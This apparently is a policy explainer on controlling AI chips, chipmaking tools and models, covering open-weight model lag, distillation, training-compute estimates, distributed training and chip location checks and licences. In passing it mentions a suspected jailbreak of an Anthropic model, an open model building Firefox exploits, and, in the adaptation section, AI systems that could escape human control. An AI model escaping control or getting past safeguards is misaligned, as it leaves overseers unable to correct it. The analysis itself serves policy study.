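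Refusing service would also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. The same type of machine prints chips for cars and household appliances, and a sudden fall in Chinese production could raise prices worldwide. Refusal would also give Chinese chipmakers a much stronger reason to accept Aishengna's machines despite their faults, and Aishengna most needs those chipmakers' test results. ASML would lose income too. Its servicing division earned €3.29 billion from customers in all countries in the third quarter of 2026, about 28 per cent of total sales.

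The original bill would have banned servicing at the five companies. Faisal reports that negotiators have since softened it to require ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines. Officials could then approve repairs at a factory making ordinary chips and refuse them at one making Ascend dies. ASML's engineers would also keep visiting the factories they were allowed to service, where they can see which machines are running and whether any have moved. American officials lost that kind of information about supercomputers when supercomputers stopped needing regular maintenance.

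## The spread of AI models and the computing they need, 2023 to 2026

Withholding AI chips and chipmaking machines makes the most sense if the software has spread, and so far it has only partly spread. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the trained parameters of their best models on their own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Other developers, most of the leading ones Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The models available to download are slightly behind the best ones, and several groups have tried to measure the gap.

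### How far open models lag

The usual way to measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones is to take its test score and look up when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Other estimates of the general lag are similar. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from the three months it measured in October 2025. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, puts it at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete.

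These figures probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The figures also leave out closed models that companies have built but not released.

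Hacking ability worries governments most at the moment, and the evidence on it is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on longer exercises, which put it four to seven months behind closed models. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports that lag for the newer GLM-5.3. But the American government's testing centre, CAISI, put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. The testers used different tasks, which could easily account for a difference of two or three months.

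Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Amodei was talking about a narrower set of skills, so this doesn't refute him, and Barry's later figure is within Amodei's range.

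Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have had little effect on Chinese developers or on the copies people already had.

### Learning from another model's outputs

A developer can learn from a closed model without seeing its parameters. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. People often call this distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it with Claude.

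Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates how much computing power distillation saves. Some of its best evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, an open model that works through problems step by step. Developers trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's answers, then tested them on competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
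|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Small Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small models kept most of the skill in mathematics but lost much of the skill in science. Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%, and the smallest model did only a little better than that.

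Distillation can pass on R1's abilities with only about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the computing a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks. But Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so distillation would narrow that gap but not close it. Developers still have to do expensive trial-and-error training themselves, and companies with closed models can withhold their strongest ones from customers who might copy them.

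Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* attributes even less to distillation. It argues that Moonshot got most of its results from better data, algorithms and training tasks, and that copying American models contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". It bases this judgement on how strong Kimi K3 is and does not measure the effect of distillation. If it is right, American companies could block every Chinese customer without slowing Moonshot much.

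### The June 2026 order

The United States briefly tried to control access to the models themselves. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within four days, the government told it to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, possibly because a user's location doesn't show their nationality.

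Anthropic complained that US officials gave no details of their security concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026). The company believed officials had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) gives a similar explanation. The Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, still without explaining them, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

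American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* treats the order as a sign that export controls are expanding from chips to AI models. Lawfare objects to this kind of improvised approval, in which the standards are unknown and the legal authority is contested. It adds that such approval wouldn't cover risky models that a company uses only internally.

Access to a hosted model is much easier to cut off than access to a chip, because Anthropic could disable its models almost at once but nobody can switch off a smuggled H100. An order to cut off foreign access would deny foreigners at most the lead that closed models have over models such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. That lead is currently a matter of months.

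### Three uses of hardware

Any ordinary computer could run encryption software, but an AI model is useless without enough memory and processing power. The amount needed depends on whether someone wants to run one copy, run many copies, or train a new model.

To run one copy, the hardware has to hold the model's parameters:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. One standard server with eight H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, can hold it. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes at the same precision, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Alibaba released a very popular open model of that size in August 2026.

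Chip controls can't do much about this use. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that export controls are useless for stopping people from stacking eight chips in a basement.

Running a model at large scale is different because the hardware needed grows with the number of copies. A company with millions of users needs a lot of it, as would an attacker running thousands of automated hackers at once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce it, so a chip shortage immediately limits how much a country can run at this scale. Hardware controls can limit a country's total AI use, but they are much worse at stopping a particular user, who can rent chips at several sites or use weaker ones such as the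 H20.

Training a leading model takes the most hardware in one go. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its more speculative figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Suppose an H100 manages 400 trillion useful operations a second. In three months it would do about 3.2 × 10²¹, so the number of chips would be:

Kimi K2.5: 5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 1,800

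GPT-5: 6.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 21,000

China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and no realistic chip control could stop a well-funded Chinese company from getting 1,800 of them. But developers use most of their compute for experiments rather than for the final training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and says that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Chip controls can make it much harder for Chinese companies to match spending on that scale.

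### How fast the requirement falls

The computing needed for a given ability falls every year, as developers find better algorithms and training data. One way to estimate the rate is to pick a level of ability and fit a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. Another is to fit a statistical model of compute, ability and time to many AI models at once.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the main estimates, including one from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from different tests on a common scale. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which fits a separate line for each level of ability and averages the results.

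| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model of 231 language models | 3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model | 6-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparison of models | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Fitted lines, weighted average | 60-fold |
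| Epoch AI | Judgement from all the evidence | 10-fold, probably between 2 and 50 |

The estimates differ so much partly because there are few data points. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the compute. Treated as a rate of progress, that is a 240-million-fold improvement per year. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI was better at training models than xAI. Distillation also distorts the figures, because researchers usually count the compute used to train the new model but not the compute used to train the model it learned from.

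Researchers also disagree about who benefits from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compared old and new model designs in small experiments. At the smallest scale, the new methods were only about 8 times as efficient, while a standard estimate for the decade is 22,000 times. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its advantage grows with the size of the training run.

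*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses this work to break down a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Methods that help only at large scale account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for those working at smaller scales. If that is right, someone with little hardware gains far less from progress than the headline rates suggest. However, Gundlach's team extrapolated from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than a big training run, and did not test improvements in data or in later stages of training.

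The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the test. Much of this fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. After removing these two effects, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the efficiency of running models improved about 3-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. The finding is more than a year old, and the Qwen results above suggest that small models may match frontier models on some tests while containing much less knowledge. Even so, a year is a very short time for a capability to move from a large data centre to a gaming computer.

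### How long someone has to wait

These rates give a rough estimate of how long a chip shortage can keep someone from training a model with a particular ability. Suppose the training takes R times the hardware that the person can afford. Efficiency improves g-fold a year, and a given sum of money buys h times as much computing power each year. After t years the shortfall has shrunk by a factor of (gh)ᵗ. The wait ends when this equals R:

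t = ln(R) ÷ ln(gh)

Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power available per dollar has doubled about every two years, so h is about 1.4. For someone with a ten-thousandth of the necessary hardware and g = 3:

t = ln(10,000) ÷ ln(3 × 1.4) = 9.21 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 6.4 years

The answer depends heavily on g.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Basis | Wait when R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Only gains that help at every scale | 22 years |
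| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 8.9 years |
| 3 | Older estimates | 6.4 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.5 years |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 2.2 years |
| 60 | MIRI's average | 2.1 years |

The 22-year figure is an extreme case, because someone with a ten-thousandth of a frontier company's hardware would still get some of the large-scale gains. Two to nine years is a more reasonable range.

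The same formula shows how long a control can delay someone. Cutting their hardware tenfold multiplies R by ten, which adds ln(10) ÷ ln(gh) to the wait, or about 19 months if g is 3 and about 10 months if g is 10. Stopping them from ever getting better hardware (h = 1) would lengthen the 3.5-year wait only to 4 years, because most of the progress comes from software.

The leading Chinese developers, with about a tenth of the compute of the leading American ones, should therefore be at least 10 months behind. The measured lag is shorter. The formula assumes a fixed budget, but the Chinese developers have been buying more hardware every year, and they can learn from American models and published research. The tests may also overstate how capable their models are.

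The formula also assumes that people have to train the model themselves. If a company publishes a model with the ability they want, they only have to be able to run it. An individual then waits for the open-weight lag plus the time until a small enough version appears, and the total could be well under two years. Chip controls affect this wait only by slowing the companies that publish models.

### Why leaders stay ahead

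Pilz and colleagues argue that cheaper training doesn't remove the leaders' advantage. They imagine a large company, a smaller one and an individual, who each spend a fixed amount. As training becomes more efficient, the large company reaches a new ability first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has used the same improvements to build something better.

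In the example above, someone with a ten-thousandth of the leader's hardware catches up with today's frontier in 3.5 years. But over those years the leader's hardware also becomes 10,000 times as effective, so the ratio between them stays the same. In practice the ratio may well grow, because leaders raise their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their best methods secret.

A chip control can therefore preserve a gap between countries for a long time without keeping any particular ability scarce for long. A small lead may decide the outcome of direct competition, such as an air battle or a contest between hackers and defenders. It matters much less once an ability has little room to improve. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so having the world's best digit reader is little advantage. Similarly, a model that can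 already guide a beginner through making a known pathogen is dangerous without further improvement.

### Training across many sites

Controls that depend on finding large data centres could also become less effective if developers can spread training across several sites. Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results at every step. In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that cut this communication about 500-fold in the company's experiments. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then combine their changes and start again from the result.

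In 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used a version of this to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers on three continents. Covenant-72B, from early 2026, is one of the largest models that anyone has trained over ordinary internet connections. The usual approximation for training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

INTELLECT-1: 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²²

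Covenant-72B: 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

This is an eightfold increase in less than a year and a half. Kimi K2.5 still took about 12 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and GPT-5 about 140 times as much.

Companies with fast private networks can train models across data centres with far more compute. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several of its own data centres in 2023, probably with around 100 times the compute of Covenant-72B.

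Spreading a training run across several sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so it doesn't help a country that has too few. But it weakens limits that apply to each site, much as clusters of ordinary computers weakened the supercomputer thresholds. Three data centres, each just under the 760-H100 limit in the November 2026 rule on rented chips, would together have enough computing power for a run the size of Kimi K2.5's. The rule counts connected sites as one, but officials would first have to discover the connection.

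### Using the delay to prepare

If an ability will spread anyway, delaying it helps only if people use the extra time. Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner accepts that export controls can reduce the number of organisations able to build frontier models, but argues against using them to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner hack a power grid, away from everyone indefinitely. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until ordinary soil contained enough. Inspectors would then have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* adds that even actual nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and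 that they were enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium.

Toner would like governments to use the buffer to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, get the newest AI abilities into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Toner also supports modest delays to open releases and earlier forecasts of dangerous abilities, because both lengthen the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for the same approach, arguing that restricting AI development gets less practical as the number of developers grows and that it blocks useful applications as well as harmful ones.

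Open models' lag behind the frontier may give defenders too little time. If open models are four to seven months behind on hacking, a power company would have to replace equipment in less time than it normally takes to choose a supplier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a more hopeful view from Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used an open model to help defend itself during a security breach. In the same article, Papadatos, a critic of open releases, calls the argument overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

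Fixing a software flaw can help attackers exploit it. In the Firefox browser, for example, a fix can become public before users get the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies could send out updates faster, which is the kind of adaptation Toner wants. But many hospitals and factories are slow to install updates, and some of their equipment no longer gets any.

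Having a better AI than the attacker may not be enough, either. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable biology model may not find a cure for something a weaker model helped design. Toner admits that the strategy could fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, and says it may not help against AI systems that escape human control.

The case for preparation is stronger in biology than this suggests, because an attacker still needs physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous virus, much as chemical suppliers have to check buyers of drug ingredients. These checks still work when the attacker has an excellent AI model. A hacker needs only a computer and an internet connection, so suppliers have no similar ingredient to withhold.

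## Location checks and locks built into AI chips, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers and lawmakers have proposed several ways for the American government to keep some control over AI chips after they are sold. The mildest is to send inspectors to count the chips. Stronger proposals would make each chip show roughly where it is, limit which other chips it can work with, or stop it from working without a valid licence.

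### Inspections and inventories

Inspections are the easiest place to start because they don't require changes to the chip. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten checks that officials, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year. They rate paperwork checks as weak, since people can forge documents, and on-site inspections as effective but expensive. Inspectors would compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with export records. Those records show how many chips a customer has received, but not how many it still has.

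In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly tried to fool an inspector with dummy servers that carried the maker's labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone who guides a visit and making sure the equipment runs. Video inspections would be cheaper, but a company could fake the video with AI, so the auditor would have to give staff unpredictable instructions.

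Another idea is to pick a few serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. If a share q of the owner's chips is missing and officials ask for n chips, the chance that they ask for at least one missing chip is about:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips were missing, 20 requests would expose the owner about 88 per cent of the time. Honest owners would lose little, because data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one group of 1,056. But the government would need a central register of chips, and embassy staff would have to recognise a chip with a false serial number.

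### How a delay limits distance

A location check can run much more often than an inspection. It works like this:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the maker stored inside it, and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so:

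maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. A signal can travel at most 300 kilometres per millisecond and has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southern island province, is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 12.7 milliseconds. The chip therefore can't be in China, provided the key is still inside it.

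The chip is probably much closer than 600 kilometres, because signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight. The time the chip spends signing also counts as travel time, so each millisecond of signing adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance.

A single reply doesn't show which country the chip is in, because the area within 600 kilometres of Singapore also includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a better estimate that combines delays from several servers with past measurements of their connections. But the estimate assumes normal network speeds, so an owner with an unusually fast private line could distort it.

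A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres of the server, and the chip could be in the next building on a congested network. Officials would have to treat slow or missing replies as a reason to investigate, and the servers would have to be close to the chips. A server in Hanoi, roughly 130 kilometres from China, would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border.

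The method also depends on keeping the key secret. Someone who copied it could answer the server from a nearby computer while the chip was somewhere else. An attacker might also take over the server. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware may not be secure enough, and new chips may be necessary.

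Location checks miss chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running and online to reply. They also can't show who is using a chip, so chips in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting them.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is only about the price of 500 H100s.

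### Connection limits and licences

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues discussed a connection limit that would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, such as those in the same server. The limit would slow the training of leading models, but most small customers would hardly notice it because they can manage with one server.

A lock that limits connections between chips would probably become less effective over time. The October 2022 export rule also targeted these connections, and Nvidia's A800, which had slower connections, was still a very good chip. Training methods such as DiLoCo, which need much less communication, make slow connections less of a handicap.

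A chip could be designed to stop working when its licence runs out. The licence would be a signed digital permission, issued by the maker or a government, for a certain period or amount of computing. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. He now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence check before an advanced chip could connect.

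If a licence lasts 90 days and a chip is useful for five years, a smuggler who can't renew the licence gets at most about 5 per cent of the chip's useful life. But a front company in Malaysia could keep renewing licences for chips it had already sent to China, unless each renewal required a location check or an inspection.

Some researchers want to go further and add a secure processor that makes the chip follow agreed rules wherever it is. They call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a strong version would make location checks unnecessary. But it would need far better protection against tampering than a simple location check does.

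### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later with Foster and six other members. The Senate bill would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have required officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them.

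The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares this version's deadlines with those in the original bill.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
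|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year |
| Rules on reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms | Compulsory within 2 more years, if officials judge them appropriate | Optional within 2 more years |

Under the new version, the Commerce Department could choose from roughly four options:

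- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- statements by an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- delay-based location checks
- another method that Commerce considers reliable

Commerce could therefore carry out the law without building anything into a chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects to the word "periodic", because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The wording doesn't rule out surprise visits, but it doesn't require them.

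The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more government employees and cost $12 million by 2031. The estimate covers writing rules, handling licences, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. Private companies would presumably have to do most of the checking.

In June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding similar text to the annual defence bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The amendment would give Commerce 210 days to report to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. It would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a lock that responds to the chip's location, or physical changes to the hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed too great a burden on American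 companies facing foreign competition.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers were moving three export control measures into the defence bill: the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Faisal says the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months.

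Senator Tim Scott approved all three measures on 3 December 2026. Negotiators had not published the final text by 5 December, so the Chip Security Act's options and deadlines could still change. If it becomes law that month with the committee's deadlines, the first mechanisms will be due by December 2027. Stronger ones might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, if Commerce requires them at all.

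### What Nvidia reportedly told Foster

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

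Foster cosponsored the bill, so he has an interest in saying it would work, but other evidence supports him. Engineers have already built a basic version of the check for H100s. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in. It does this without GPS, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

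This evidence shows that owners can locate their chips if they want to. A smuggler would not install Nvidia's optional software, and no public evidence shows how well any of these systems would resist an owner trying to fool it. The industry's word "untested" is therefore fair, but "infeasible" is much harder to defend, especially since the committee's version also accepts ordinary inspections.

### Security, privacy and trust

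The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a flaw in the mechanism could also expose users in the United States, because American and foreign customers buy the same chips. Attackers might locate sensitive government chips or disable them. The danger is much greater with a licence that can stop a chip than with a location check, which only requires the chip to send a signed reply. This is a good reason to start with location checks and keep any shutdown feature separate. The June amendment directed officials to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when considering stronger mechanisms.

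Privacy is easier to protect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure device that could measure its distance from a server without identifying itself, then confirm that it was in an allowed area without revealing where. Ordinary delay measurements are also usually too imprecise to identify a building, although a server very close to the chip could locate it much more exactly.

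Buyers may still not trust the chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had met Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

There is no public evidence that the H20 could be shut down remotely, and Beijing had its own reasons to discourage imports. But the Senate bill already included a requirement that officials study ways to modify illegally acquired chips, so Chinese buyers had reason to worry about future chips.

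Foreign customers could ignore the Clipper chip because they could use cheap software instead, but buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives. Many would probably accept location checks in return for faster export approval, a possible benefit suggested in the Senate bill. They would be less willing to accept a remote shutdown, because they could lose the use of their computers in a diplomatic dispute. As foreign chips improve, buyers will also be freer to refuse these controls.

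### Chips already sold

The AI chips already in use have no compulsory location checks. The June amendment would apply when someone exported a chip or transferred it abroad, so it would not cover chips that stayed where they were. A firmware update could add checks to some older chips, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

Older chips would matter less as new ones arrived. The computing power that chip companies add each quarter has been doubling every nine months. If the world's total grows at the same rate, today's chips will provide about a sixteenth of it in three years. They could still run many copies of existing models, and smugglers would probably pay extra for chips without a lock.

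### What would help a lock last

A lock is more likely to last if the device regularly needs something from its maker. A GPS receiver without a speed limit can work for years without its maker's help. An AI chip can too, though its owner will probably want software updates, repairs and newer chips. Renewable licences would require regular contact.

Locks are also easier to enforce when the chips have a few large users. Once programmers had found ways around DJI's flight limits, ordinary drone pilots could install the altered software. The owner of a large data centre, by contrast, has a known address and a business to lose. If removing a lock takes physical work on every chip, the owner also has to repeat that work thousands of times. But if removal cost $2,000 for each $25,000 chip, it would raise the price by only 8 per cent, much less than the extra that Chinese buyers have paid for smuggled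 chips. To deter a rich buyer, the lock would have to make removal slow or likely to ruin the chip.

Physical inspections are the best backup for location checks. An inspector can look for signs of tampering and ask to see a particular chip, in case a computer somewhere else has been responding to the checks in its place. But China is unlikely to let American inspectors look for smuggled chips in its data centres. Inspections and location checks are therefore most useful in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where officials may still be able to stop the next shipment. Once a chip has reached China, a licence that expires would be more useful, because the chip would stop working even if nobody could find it.
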